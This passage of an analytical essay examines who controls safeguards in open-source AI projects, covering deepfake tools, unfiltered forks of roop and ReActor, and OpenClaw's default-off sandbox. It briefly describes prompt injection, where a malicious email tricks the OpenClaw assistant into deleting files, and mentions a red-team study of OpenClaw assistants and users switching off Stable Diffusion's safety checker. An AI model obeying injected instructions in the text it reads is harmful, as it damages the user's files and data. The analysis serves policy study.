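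The leaders' fear of a fork is also in some tension with their belief that refusing support works. If users need the project's help badly enough for refusal to deter them, a fork without experienced helpers should struggle to attract them. A fork is more dangerous if users can manage without that help, but then refusing support achieves less. The two beliefs are consistent only if skilled helpers would move to the fork too. One participant said that most of the community was rather hostile to people who asked for tips on making pornography, so it is not obvious who would have answered questions on the new forum.

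Users whom the moderators turned away could still get help elsewhere, even if nobody forked the project. The leaders complained that a competing deepfake project's GitHub page linked directly to a pornography site, whose forums provided technical support.

Other projects also set rules without adding technical barriers. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025), a study of the software behind sexual deepfakes, gives the example of FaceSwap, an open-source program that has a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content but no real technical obstacle to making it.

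### Pressure from Google, GitHub and Discord

Some of the project's good behaviour was a response to actions by outside companies. After media coverage associated the project with non-consensual pornography, Google removed it from search results. GitHub required visitors to log in to see the project's code, and Discord banned some of its members.

One leader said the project's public statements were a reaction to these measures. He worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images that people had posted in old discussion threads. He also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had required before it would remove the need to log in. Another leader recalled that the statement came from a spontaneous agreement among people who "all happened to be in the same place". Both accounts may be partly true, since outside pressure can prompt people to write down what they already believe.

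The leaders sometimes cared more about reputation than about misuse itself. Widder asked one leader how he would feel if somebody used the program for something he disagreed with. The leader said he wouldn't feel particularly bad, because he wasn't naïve, but it would bother him if the result went viral with his project's name attached.

The companies' pressure worked because the project depended on them. Volunteers can copy code in minutes, but the copy wouldn't inherit the project's place in Google's results. People would also need to be able to find an unfiltered fork, so harsh treatment by a search engine or hosting site would make it a less attractive alternative. However, the project responded by changing only how it presented itself in its statements, its code of conduct and the pictures in its discussion threads, which didn't require changing the program.

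The leaders also thought the treatment was unfair, since the competitor that linked to a pornography site had apparently not faced the same restrictions. Widder and colleagues add that it was unclear whether the project had broken GitHub's rules. Uneven enforcement gives maintainers little reason to be careful, and it lets users who dislike one project's rules switch to another project.

### Harms of implementation and harms of use

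Widder and colleagues explain the project's difficulty by distinguishing implementation harms from use harms. An implementation harm comes from a fault in the code, algorithm or data, which developers can fix without changing what the software is for. A use harm occurs when the software works as its makers intended, but someone uses it for a purpose they did not intend.

Open source makes faults in code easier to find. One participant described a closed-source deepfake app, built on the original face-swapping algorithm, with a hidden program that used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Anyone can inspect open code for hidden programs like this, and the project's records show who wrote each line. But inspection doesn't help with pornographic deepfakes, because they aren't caused by a fault in the code, and outsiders can see almost nothing of what people do with the program. The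 crash logs did show some of this use, but the leader who received them preferred not to look at them.

The paper treats the distinction as a continuum, because a program's design makes some uses easier than others. A content filter, for example, is ordinary code that developers can inspect and improve, but its purpose is to change how people use the program. Because the code is open, strangers can check whether the filter is fair, and they can also delete it.

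Widder has contrasted the deepfake project with a NASA space mission he studied. Everyone at NASA agreed that crashing the spacecraft would be bad, so the software's developers and users wanted the same thing. The deepfake developers had no such agreement with their users, most of whom they would never meet.

### Six suggestions

The study ends with six ideas for projects, platforms and researchers, which its authors call tentative:

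1. Project leaders should say publicly which uses they consider unethical, and enforce this by banning people and refusing support.
2. They should teach users about the harm that misuse of their particular program does to its victims.
3. They should consider technical restrictions, and researchers should study how long these last and what effect they have.
4. Platforms and researchers should look for ways to make the later uses of code more visible, so that a project's reputation depends partly on them.
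5. Platforms should publish policies that take later uses into account, and enforce them consistently.
6. Researchers and platforms should publicise and study Ethical Source licences, which forbid listed harmful uses.

The third idea shows that the paper does not treat the leaders' case against filters as settled. The paper repeats the fear of splintering the community, but treats a filter's durability as something to measure.

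Teaching users about victims is appealing because it doesn't depend on controlling the code. The evidence cited for it comes from other settings, where increasing people's empathy for victims had some effect. It may also fail to reach the users who worried participants, because those users never came to the community for help and would be the hardest to teach. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, lists hobbyist developers' adoption of safety practices as an open problem and finds that efforts to educate developers remain understudied.

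Licences might deter companies more than they deter anonymous users. In the Stack Overflow article, Widder concedes that anonymous users might have made pornography whatever the licence said. Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leader of the Ethical Source movement, told him that misuse by companies is perhaps more pressing, and that companies' lawyers care very much about licence terms.

### What developers have said since

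More recent interviews repeat much of what the deepfake developers said about their lack of control, but offer less support for the idea that users will flee from rules. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who alter image-generating models, most of them as a hobby, and share the results on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face or in Discord groups. Several described their models as "out of control" after release. One had seen pornographic images that others had made with his model against his wishes.

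Yet 12 of the 19 creators thought platforms must ban models capable of serious harm, such as those that make sexual images of children. The creators also believed that strict moderation helps a platform in the long run by attracting a broader range of users. The deepfake leader predicted nearly the opposite, that restrictions would drive everyone away. Neither side had figures to support its view. The creators were also talking about rules on a shared website, which may annoy people less than a filter on their own computers.

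The other seven had doubts about strict policies. They mainly worried that they couldn't promise their own models were safe, because they had built them on other people's models and couldn't foresee what users would do with them. A man who made memes of footballers thought a ban on models of real people would be unfair to him. Another developer blamed demand, saying that audiences want offensive images and that "ethics are boring".

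Kang and colleagues provide some evidence that new rules could drive people away. One participant said the community was very sensitive to new policies because people want a free place to express themselves. The researchers infer that creators might move to another platform if changes were abrupt or careless, but they did not observe anyone moving.

Their findings on community rules give less reason to hope that moderators can replace a filter. Participants' groups had rules against copying another member's model without credit, and could expel people for it. They did not strictly enforce rules against models that could cause explicit harm unless the harm affected a member. The deepfake project was much stricter and issued immediate bans. A fork of that project without its moderators would have lost a real safeguard, but many communities have no such moderation.

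The developers also had different views on watermarks. Some of the image creators liked the idea of marking each picture with a link to their model, because it would advertise their work. Three suggested letting users choose whether the mark appeared, which would suit honest users but do little to expose deceptive pictures.

These answers may present the developers too favourably. In pilot interviews, Kang and colleagues noticed signs that participants were giving the answers they thought sounded responsible. They therefore began the main interviews with common public concerns, then asked whether anything similar had come up in participants' own work.

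In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 developers in the United States and Europe how they document the generative models they publish. Some doubted that the norms of responsible AI applied to open source at all. One said that developers could only speculate about how people might misuse a model, because anybody could download it. Others passed responsibility for checking bias and performance to the makers of the original model or to the users of their own.

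Organisational support made a large difference. A developer whose employer had an ethics team said the team had tried to make his model produce offensive content and had helped write the section on risks. A developer in an academic group without such help said that people who build models "don't really know where to start". Tang and colleagues asked about documentation rather than filters, but their finding suggests that a volunteer project may leave out a filter because nobody in it knows how to build and test a good one, whatever its leaders think about forks.

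The argument that misuse is inevitable has also lasted. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running language models on one's own computer. Members in the sample wanted to be able to alter models freely and saw little risk in it. They thought there would always be bad actors, whether or not open models were available. That may well be true, but open models could still affect how many bad actors there are and how much they can do.

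Written records show the same habit of passing responsibility to others. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face for references to the European Union's AI Act, which places obligations on people who publish models. References were rare, and some of the pages that mentioned the law assigned responsibility to downstream users.

Researchers can interview only those who agree to talk. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) looked at ten open-weight video models and found that most of their developers reported nothing about preventing sexual deepfakes. Its authors wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply, from the makers of CogVideoX, who said they had removed some sexual material from the training data and tested what the model could produce. *Position* warns that researchers who investigate hobbyist communities risk harassment and the publication of their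 private details. The deepfake project that gave Widder access was unusually open to questions about ethics, and the people most likely to use an unfiltered fork are probably especially reluctant to answer them.

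## Who was able to add or withhold safeguards in five AI projects

The deepfake project's leaders could have merged a filter without asking anyone. Many other AI projects split control between companies, volunteers and whoever supplies the computers, so it is harder to tell who can add or block a safeguard.

Linåker and colleagues give the widest view of this, from interviews with developers from 14 open language-model projects. They searched Hugging Face for models that others had adapted more than 100 times, listed the 250 most downloaded, and chose a varied set of projects. They also chose some because they were known for open collaboration, such as EleutherAI and BigScience.

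Researchers found five kinds of organisation among open-source AI projects. Some projects belong to one company, as Llama does. Others belong to one research institute, such as AI Singapore, which requires a contract for most outside contributions. Several institutes may also share a project under a grant agreement, which is how OpenGPT-X divided its work among ten German organisations. The other two kinds rely on volunteers and are sponsored by either a non-profit or a company. At SpeakLeash, a Polish non-profit, volunteers gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text, but the founders made the critical decisions about training.

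In all five, a limited group controlled the training, and outsiders became much more involved after release, when anyone could fine-tune the model.

Safety hardly came up in the interviews, apart from copyright and data licensing, which the researchers call striking. This may be partly because they asked how people collaborate, why they do so and who makes decisions. The projects were also all successful and well known, and their developers may have described themselves favourably. We have to look at particular cases to see who prevails when a safeguard is at stake.

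| Project | Who held authority | Safeguard at issue | Who could block or undo it | Fork over the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | Stability AI, Runway and a university group | A delay for more safety work | Any partner that had the weights | No, a partner published the model itself |
| BigScience's BLOOM, a language model | Working groups, with Hugging Face having the final say | Limits on use; removal of personal data | Hugging Face before training; afterwards, users who ignored the licence | No prominent one |
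| BigCode's StarCoder, a model that writes code | Leaders from Hugging Face and ServiceNow, with working groups | Limits on use; removal of personal data; opt-outs | The leaders before training; afterwards, users who ignored the licence | No prominent one |
| VibeVoice, a speech generator | Microsoft | Withdrawal of the code | Anyone with a copy | Yes, volunteers continued the code |
| OpenClaw, an AI assistant | Its founder, later supported by a foundation | Isolation of the assistant from the rest of the computer | The founder for the default; each user for their own copy | None known to have changed the default |

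### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Researchers at the university LMU Munich and the video-tools company Runway developed the method behind it, and Stability AI, a start-up, supplied computing power. The first public version came out in August 2022 under a licence that restricted how people could use it. Its code included a checker that blanked out pictures it classified as sexual, but users soon worked out how to switch the checker off.

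Stability AI then held back version 1.5, but Runway published the weights on Hugging Face on 20 October 2022. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take them down, saying they were its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied publicly that Runway and the university had created the model, and thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power. Stability AI soon withdrew its request, and the weights stayed up.

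Daniel Jeffries, then Stability AI's chief information officer, wrote in a public post that the company had delayed the release because regulators and the public wanted it to do more to stop people using the model illegally or to hurt others. He also feared that if developers ignored these demands, nobody would be able to release powerful open models in future. Valenzuela's reply was about who had made the model, so it does not show whether Runway objected to the safety work.

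As in the unilateralist's curse, a partner with the weights and a plausible right to publish them could end the delay alone, without forking anything. Stability AI could have reduced that risk by making a clear agreement about releases before it supplied the computers.

The harm caused by the early release is hard to estimate. The previous version was already public and had similar abilities, so a few more weeks of delay would have achieved little unless Stability AI had used them to change the model. Stability AI did filter sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0, which it released the following month. Version 1.5 became one of the most popular starting points for derivative models. Other people had uploaded copies of it long before Runway deleted its own from Hugging Face in August 2024.

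### BigScience and BigCode

BigScience shows that a large group can agree on safeguards before it releases a model. The project first invited 200 to 300 people, then opened to everyone and attracted around 1,000 participants. They joined working groups on subjects such as data, modelling and organisation. Between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on the project full time, and most of the company's staff took part.

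Participants with legal and ethical expertise drafted a use-restricted licence for the project's model, BLOOM, which came out in July 2022. Among other uses, the licence bans spreading false information to harm others. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must pass on the same restrictions.

The project also removed some personal data before training. Its programmers used pattern-matching rules to find and blank out details such as email addresses and identity numbers. They applied the rules only to text from a general web crawl, about 38% of the training text, because they thought it posed the greatest risk to privacy. They accepted that the rules would sometimes delete harmless text.

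Deciding all this by committee was slow. A developer from EleutherAI told Linåker and colleagues that after BigScience he thought committees were "very inefficient ways to reach consensus". In his view, a decision that must guide dozens of people is a compromise. A compromise may still be enough to produce a safeguard. A participant who wanted a stricter licence and one who wanted no restrictions could both accept a short list of banned uses, particularly if they cared more about finishing the model than about the licence.

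Several features of BigScience probably helped. People joined knowing that the project put weight on ethics, so those who strongly disliked restrictions had less reason to take part. The French government had subsidised time on a supercomputer, which the volunteers couldn't easily have obtained elsewhere. A dissenting group could have copied BigScience's code, but it would have needed another supercomputer to train a rival to BLOOM. Hugging Face could also settle a dispute if the working groups could not.

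BigCode, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started in September 2022, took a similar approach to models that write computer code. Two people, one from each company, led its steering committee, and volunteers worked in smaller groups on particular problems. The project released its main early model, StarCoder, in May 2023, also under a licence that restricted how it could be used.

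BigCode's training data came from public code on GitHub, which often contains names, email addresses and even passwords. The project paid about 1,400 people in 35 countries to mark such details in a sample of files, then used their work to train a small model that found and removed similar details in the rest. This took more effort than BigScience's pattern-matching rules, but a trained model can detect a name or password that follows no fixed pattern.

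BigCode also gave some authority to people outside the project. Programmers could look up their GitHub usernames to see whether the dataset included their code, and ask for its removal. People who downloaded the dataset agreed to move to newer versions as BigCode processed these requests. But an opt-out didn't change models that had already finished training, and someone could break the agreement by continuing to use an old copy of the dataset without BigCode noticing.

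Neither project had a prominent split over these rules. That is weak evidence about what would happen with a content filter, because the rules were much less intrusive. A user who wanted to do something the licence forbade could still run the model and might not be caught. Removing email addresses from the training text hardly affects what most people want from a language model, so few users had a reason to look for a version without that safeguard.

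### VibeVoice

Microsoft didn't need anyone else's agreement to add or withhold safeguards in VibeVoice, a system that turns a script into a realistic conversation between up to four speakers. The company published the code and weights in August 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. According to the model's documentation, its safeguards included a hidden watermark and a spoken notice that the audio was made by AI.

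In early September, Microsoft disabled the code repository. It said in a notice that people had used the system in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, and that the repository would stay closed until the company was confident that such use was no longer possible. Microsoft didn't describe the misuse, but fraud and impersonation are obvious possibilities because the system could imitate a person's voice from a short recording.

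By then other people had copies of the code and the weights, and the licence allowed them to continue. Volunteers set up a community fork to keep the code available after the official repository disappeared. In this case the safeguard, a complete withdrawal, caused the fork. Like GitHub's removal of the music program, the withdrawal affected every user, not just those misusing the software.

Microsoft's condition for reopening was also impossible to meet for the version already released, because nothing Microsoft did to its own repository could affect existing copies. It could still make the next model safer. In December 2025 it published a smaller, faster version of VibeVoice with ready-made voices, and asked people who wanted a custom voice to contact the company. Microsoft said this was partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. Leaving out the part needed to imitate a new voice is a stronger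 safeguard than a filter in the code, because a user would have to rebuild the missing part rather than delete a few lines.

### OpenClaw and its founder

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that runs on a person's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps, and can read email, change files and run commands. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 26 August 2026 it had about 81,000 forks on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Most forks on GitHub, however, are personal copies rather than rival projects.

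Unlike the deepfake program, OpenClaw usually harms its own user first if it malfunctions, for example by deleting the wrong files or sending a password to a thief. Users therefore have a selfish reason to want safeguards, though some of the private messages and documents at risk belong to other people.

In February 2026 Steinberger took a job at OpenAI. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger explained that he wanted a proper structure for the project. He hoped it would remain a place for people who want to own their data, and would support more models and companies (MacStories, *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*).

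The foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff. Its purpose, according to OpenClaw's announcement, is to keep the software open, independent and under the MIT licence. The University of Michigan is its largest donor and OpenAI is another major one. Technical control remains with one person rather than a committee. According to the announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones," and the foundation's job is to provide good governance, stable funding and salaries.

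Steinberger now shares some control over releases. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, on the OpenClaw blog, he writes that he used to publish every release alone but now does so with a foundation employee, and that each release has to pass automated checks and be signed off. Having a second person makes it harder for one mistake or stolen account to affect every user, but that person doesn't necessarily have a veto over which safeguards are on by default.

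He also works for one of the foundation's donors, where he leads a team working on improvements that OpenAI and OpenClaw share. OpenAI has promised to respect the project's independence. There is no sign that OpenAI chose OpenClaw's security defaults, but the arrangement is less neutral than one might expect of a foundation.

### Why OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default

A sandbox is a sealed-off area where a program can run without reaching everything else on a computer. The AI assistant OpenClaw can run its commands in a container, a common kind of sandbox with its own files. This limits how much OpenClaw can delete if a malicious email tricks it into deleting everything it can find.

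OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, left sandboxing off. TechSpot reported that it "remains off by default", and OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* gives the same setting. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) already described the sandbox as optional in a version that Steinberger edited on 9 January, when the software was still called Clawdbot. A May version of the same guide stated that it was off by default.

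The official reason is that OpenClaw is for one trusted person, and the assistant needs no protection from the only person giving it instructions. Under this model, OpenClaw's security policy describes running commands directly on the user's computer as expected behaviour, and tells people who need isolation to switch the sandbox on.

This deals with untrustworthy users better than with untrustworthy text. An assistant with one trusted owner still reads emails and web pages by strangers, which can contain hidden instructions that the AI model may follow. This attack is known as prompt injection. A sandbox can limit the damage but doesn't prevent the attack.

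Safeguards can also make the software less convenient. Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to make it both "really convenient for users" and safe enough by default. According to GitHub, users complained about tighter restrictions on which files the assistant could reach. The sandbox is similarly restrictive, because by default its container has no internet connection and no access to the assistant's usual working files. In the May version, users also had to build the standard container themselves, and it lacked Node, a program that some add-ons need.

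OpenClaw's developers do consider security. Their statement of the project's aims lists "security and safe defaults" as a current priority, while describing security as a deliberate trade-off against capability. Some of OpenClaw's other defaults are strict. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer, and most of its chat channels send strangers a pairing code instead of acting on their messages.

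The maintainers have also accepted some unpopularity. Steinberger writes on the OpenClaw blog that some security fixes took features away from ordinary users, even though most of the fixes dealt with threats those users would never face. He made the changes because companies had begun to rely on the software. This is evidence that maintainers can sometimes add an inconvenient safeguard, though Steinberger gives no figures on how many people left as a result.

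In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw assistants for two weeks. Steinberger objects that they disabled guardrails, gave the assistants broad powers and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". His objection about the guardrails is more reasonable than the one about the sandbox, because OpenClaw runs without a sandbox by default.

### What changed in version 2.0

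Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 933 contributors to the new version, 569 of them first-time contributors, and more than 16,000 pull requests. The team began with two goals, to simplify installation and to rebuild the browser app. It cut many configuration steps and moved others out of the initial setup so that people could start talking to their assistant sooner. Requiring every newcomer to set up a container would have delayed that, although Rudolph does not give this as the reason for leaving the sandbox off.

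Other protections did improve. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the installer now stops if it would expose OpenClaw to a network without a login. TechSpot lists further changes, including approvals that expire when an automated task changes and a way to keep passwords out of the chat history. These measures interrupt people less than a sandbox does, which may be why they were easier to turn on for everyone.

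Version 2.0 also weakens the official case for leaving the sandbox off by default. The security policy justifies that default by assuming a single trusted user, but the new version lets several people share a live session with one assistant. Pogorelec notes that OpenClaw's developers openly say the sharing controls are not a security boundary. Steinberger himself advises groups to give separate assistants to people who don't trust one another and to turn on sandboxing. A sensible compromise would be to turn the sandbox on automatically whenever somebody shares a session and let solo users choose.

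The number of contributors made little difference to who could add or withhold safeguards. Hundreds of people can improve the software without any of them having authority to change a contested default. A contributor could propose the change in a pull request, but Steinberger makes the final technical decisions.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Outside experts can find faults that a project's own developers miss. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited OpenClaw as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own account, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, none of them critical. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. The developers fixed everything they could act on, in version 2.0 and in a long-term support release.

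Several of the faults involved permissions. The assistant might check whether it was allowed to do one thing and then do something slightly different, or a long-running task might continue after its owner had withdrawn permission. Fixing these faults makes OpenClaw's existing restrictions more reliable, but it doesn't settle whether the sandbox should be on, because a setting that works as designed isn't a vulnerability in this sense.

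Maintainers use a similar distinction to handle security reports. Between 10 January and 30 April, OpenClaw received 1,309 reports, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 that claimed a critical flaw. Steinberger says many of the bad reports complain that an assistant designed to run commands can run commands. He is probably right that most such reports are useless. But the written trust model that maintainers cite when they close reports also defines what counts as a flaw. A critic who thinks the default itself is dangerous therefore has to argue with Steinberger about the design.

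### NanoClaw and other ways to isolate the assistant

People who wanted stronger isolation could get it without persuading Steinberger. Gavriel Cohen, a programmer, released NanoClaw on 31 January 2026. It puts every assistant in a container from the start, with access only to folders the user has chosen. Cohen told VentureBeat that he would not let an assistant "run wild" on his machine.

NanoClaw appears to be new software rather than a fork. Its core has about 500 lines of code, compared with nearly 400,000 in OpenClaw, and it relies on a toolkit from the AI company Anthropic. Cohen wanted a program short enough for a person to check in an afternoon, so copying OpenClaw's code would have worked against much of that aim. Within about a week, more than 7,000 people had starred the project on GitHub. Starring a project is more like bookmarking it than installing it, but the stars show some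 demand for a stricter alternative.

Other developers kept OpenClaw and added protection around it. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw itself and a separate secure system for running it, so it is neither a fork nor a rewrite. Microsoft Scout, a workplace assistant, uses OpenClaw's technology with Microsoft's security controls. According to OpenClaw's announcement, Microsoft contributes improvements directly to the original project, but the announcement doesn't specify how much code Scout shares with OpenClaw.

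The United Nations University (UNU) has also described how an organisation can deploy OpenClaw without forking it. UNU was concerned about scale. It reported that 135,000 OpenClaw installations were exposed to the internet in early 2026, and it regards a single-user design as a security failure when a whole organisation depends on it.

An extra layer is often more attractive than a fork because its makers receive OpenClaw's official improvements and maintain only their own part. Someone who removes the filter from each new release of a face-swap program has a similar advantage.

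There is no evidence that NanoClaw, or any fork, influenced OpenClaw's defaults. The optional sandbox existed before NanoClaw, and it was still off by default seven months after NanoClaw appeared. OpenClaw's developers have published reasons that concern trusted users and convenience, and they don't mention people leaving. Competition may have affected decisions they haven't explained, but it did not produce the sandbox.

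NanoClaw is also a partial exception to the earlier point that leaving a project suits people who want to escape a safeguard better than people who want one. Cohen wanted to protect himself, so he could get that protection by writing his own program.

### Centralised and distributed control

These five projects do not show that either central or distributed control is safer. Microsoft could act at once, but it acted after releasing VibeVoice. Steinberger could turn on OpenClaw's sandbox but has chosen not to. BigScience had to satisfy many more people, yet it agreed on restrictions before publishing its model.

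Timing seems to matter more than the number of people in charge. Before release, somebody usually controls the only copy of the weights, or the computers needed to make them. Once the weights are public, even a powerful company has to compete with copies of its own model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an intermediate case, because more than one partner had the weights before the public did.

Five cases can't establish this as a general pattern. All five are famous projects that left a public record, so they may not represent volunteer teams that added a good filter without attracting attention. The cases also involve different technologies and victims. BLOOM's licence may be stricter than VibeVoice's because of how BLOOM's makers were organised, or because people who join an ethics-minded research project already want a strict licence.

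BigScience is also a poor test of fully distributed control, since Hugging Face had the final say. It shows that volunteers can help write safeguards and accept them, but it is unknown whether they would have agreed without a company able to end the argument.

None of these projects measured how much harm its decision prevented. A better study would follow projects that make the same kind of software, some of which add a filter, and compare how many users leave each one. Face-swap programs come closest to allowing this comparison.

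## What happened when face-swap projects added a content filter

A leader of the deepfake project that Widder and colleagues studied predicted that everyone would move to a fork if his program restricted what they could make. Nobody tested this on his program, but a newer program, roop, gives a rough idea of what might have happened. Roop's developers announced a filter within days of releasing the program, and other programmers published copies without one. This happened publicly on GitHub, so we can compare how much interest each version attracted.

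### Roop and its first unfiltered copies

Roop's founder, who goes by s0md3v, put the program on GitHub on 28 May 2023, according to *Roop* on Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects public data about open-source projects. Roop could put a face into a video using only one photograph of it, and the user didn't have to train a model. Some of the developers Widder interviewed had relied on the difficulty of making deepfakes to deter people with bad intentions, and Roop removed much of that difficulty.

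At first, roop's only safeguard was a request, in an early copy of its introduction on GitHub, that users get consent and not hide that a video is fake. The dated lines of *roop/README.md* (2023) show that by 1 June the developers had added a statement that a "built-in check" would stop the program from working on inappropriate media. They were already getting more requests for installation help than they could handle, but the program was only four days old, so nearly everyone who has ever used roop started after they announced the check.

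These filters usually rely on a small model that scores each picture for nudity, and the program blocks any picture above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more pornography but also blocks more harmless pictures, such as beach photographs.

On 8 June a programmer called C0untFloyd created a fork named roop-unleashed. Its introduction, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *roop-unleashed*, offers "Uncensored Deepfakes" and asks users to obey the law. Another programmer, GosuDRM, published a fork called nsfw-roop ("nsfw" stands for "not safe for work"). Some maintainers say that somebody will always publish a copy without the filter, and with roop this happened in about a week.

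Besides leaving out roop's filter, roop-unleashed added a browser interface, batch processing, and better handling of hands or hair in front of a face. Its developer, C0untFloyd, kept releasing new versions until January 2025. A user with no interest in nudity could easily have preferred it to roop.

### Why roop's founder stopped

Roop's official development ended because a developer with write access put a "problematic video" in the project's documentation, according to the founder's notice preserved in GitHub's *Roop*. The founder was taking a break in July and August 2023 and didn't find out for two weeks, until somebody got in touch about it. In the notice, the founder called this "a complete breach of trust" and no longer wanted to oversee software "with such ethical issues".

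The notice doesn't describe the video, and a later version omits the incident and mentions only a lack of interest and time. The last recorded change to the project was in August 2024.

A content filter could not have prevented this, because it checks only what users put into the program, and a developer with write access can also change what the project publishes under its own name. Roop's leader had the final say but was away, and nobody else was checking.

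The founder's departure makes roop a better test of the prediction that filters drive users to forks. The filtered original stopped receiving improvements while the unfiltered copy, roop-unleashed, kept getting them. This gave users another reason to switch and the fork an excellent opportunity to take over.

### FaceFusion and Deep-Live-Cam

Roop's users could also move to other face-swap programs, such as FaceFusion, which had 15,377 stars by the end of May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics*. FaceFusion's short GitHub description doesn't mention a filter, but the program probably had some restriction, because another programmer published a fork described as "unlocked", which had eight stars.

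The programmer was Kenneth Estanislao, known on GitHub as hacksider. He had also made roop-cam, a fork of nsfw-roop, and archived it on 22 May 2024 (GitHub, *hacksider roop-cam Discussions*). His most successful project is Deep-Live-Cam, which can use a single photograph to put someone else's face on a person during a live video call.

Deep-Live-Cam's position on filters changed. In May 2024 it had 150 stars, and its description ended with the word "uncensored". By 9 November it had 39,728 stars and the word was gone. In the introduction reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *hacksider/Deep-Live-Cam*, which dates from July 2025, the developers say a built-in check blocks nudity, graphic content and sensitive material such as war footage. They also thank GosuDRM for "the open version of roop". The most popular program in this family therefore seems to descend partly from an unfiltered copy of roop.

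It is unclear whether Deep-Live-Cam's check is on by default. According to Ecosyste.ms, the program still listed a nudity-detection library as a requirement in November 2026, which is a good sign that the code for a check exists. The promise of a check in the introduction is weaker evidence, because people who copy a project often copy its disclaimers too. The GitHub page *ReActor 1.0.3 Portable*, for another program based on roop, advertises "no forced NSFW filter" and a few lines later promises a built-in check in almost the same words as Deep-Live-Cam. In that program, the filter is an option that users can turn on.

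Deep-Live-Cam became famous in August 2024 for its live face-swapping. Creative Bloq's *OK, this viral AI live stream software is truly terrifying* is typical of the coverage. Yet roop-unleashed, which was openly unfiltered, already had a live webcam mode by March. Between May and the end of December it gained about 1,000 stars, while Deep-Live-Cam gained almost 40,000 by early November. Neither the webcam feature nor the lack of a filter was enough to make roop-unleashed a hit. Publicity probably mattered more, and perhaps ease of use did too.

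### GitHub disables ReActor

ReActor is a face-swap add-on, based on roop, for programs that generate images. One version works with a popular browser interface for Stable Diffusion, and another works with ComfyUI, where users build an image by connecting blocks called nodes.

In 2024 Gourieff, the developer of the browser version, advertised it on GitHub as "without NSFW filter (uncensored, use it on your own responsibility)". He said he had made it for "highly developed intellectual people", who could decide for themselves what was good and bad. He thought no filter would help anyone else until they understood how the universe works.

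He didn't mention forks. He objected on principle, like the deepfake developers who disliked forcing restrictions on users. He also listed the lack of a filter among the program's features, so he evidently expected it to attract people.

In January 2025 GitHub disabled the repository for ReActor's ComfyUI version. RunComfy's *ReActor Node for ComfyUI* lists that version with about 1,780 stars and a last update on 6 January.

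GitHub does not appear to have published its reason for blocking ReActor, but Gourieff seems to have thought the lack of a filter was the problem. He soon returned to GitHub with a new repository, and its introduction, reproduced in ComfyDeploy's *How comfyui-reactor-node works in ComfyUI*, describes it as based on "blocked ReActor" but with a nudity detector. His list of changes says he added the detector "to not violate GitHub rules". GitHub had proposed a rule against tools that are designed for or encourage non-consensual intimate images, in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024), but the proposal doesn't show what triggered the block. GitHub may have objected to the missing filter, to the way Gourieff advertised ReActor, or to something else, such as a complaint from a victim.

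An unfiltered copy stayed available on another hosting site, but people had to know that it existed and where to look. ComfyDeploy, a service for running ComfyUI online, listed the filtered version under the old add-on's name, which gave it some of the original's visibility.

Some users did try to get rid of the detector. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / gourieff/comfyui-reactor issues and pull requests* lists 95 bug reports, requests and proposed changes from the new project's first months. Judging by their titles, five concern the detector or its files:

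- Gourieff accepted two that made it download or start more smoothly.
- One proposal to remove it ended up closed.
- He rejected a change to what appears to be the detector's own file.
- A proposal to let users set the threshold was still open.

Most of the other entries are about crashes, failed installations and slow video. Several people complained of completely black pictures, which might have been caused by the detector or by an ordinary bug.

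The list can't include people who left without complaining, but it suggests that the filter was a small part of what the remaining users cared about. One of them asked for a way of selecting faces like the one in roop-unleashed, so at least one user liked a feature of the unfiltered program that had nothing to do with filtering.

ReActor's developer opposed filters on principle but added one because of a hosting site's rules, then kept it when users asked him to remove it. The risk of a fork did not stop him, even though an unfiltered copy of his program already existed.

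### Comparing stars and forks

No public source gives figures for all these projects on the same day. The best date for comparing the three largest is late July 2025, when Ecosyste.ms' *Topic* recorded figures for Deep-Live-Cam and FaceFusion, and its *GitHub / s0md3v / roop* recorded them for roop, within about two weeks of each other. The last count for roop-unleashed is from January 2025, in a list Ecosyste.ms published that May. The figures for the filtered versions of ReActor come from a slightly later Ecosyste.ms list.

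| Project | Filter status | Stars | Forks | Date of count | Known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roop | Check announced by 1 June 2023 | 30,054 | 6,814 | Late July 2025 | May 2023 to August 2024 |
| roop-unleashed | Advertised as uncensored | 2,501 | 585 | January 2025 | June 2023 to January 2025 |
| nsfw-roop | Advertised for adult material | 91 | 32 | About July 2023 | Mid-2023 |
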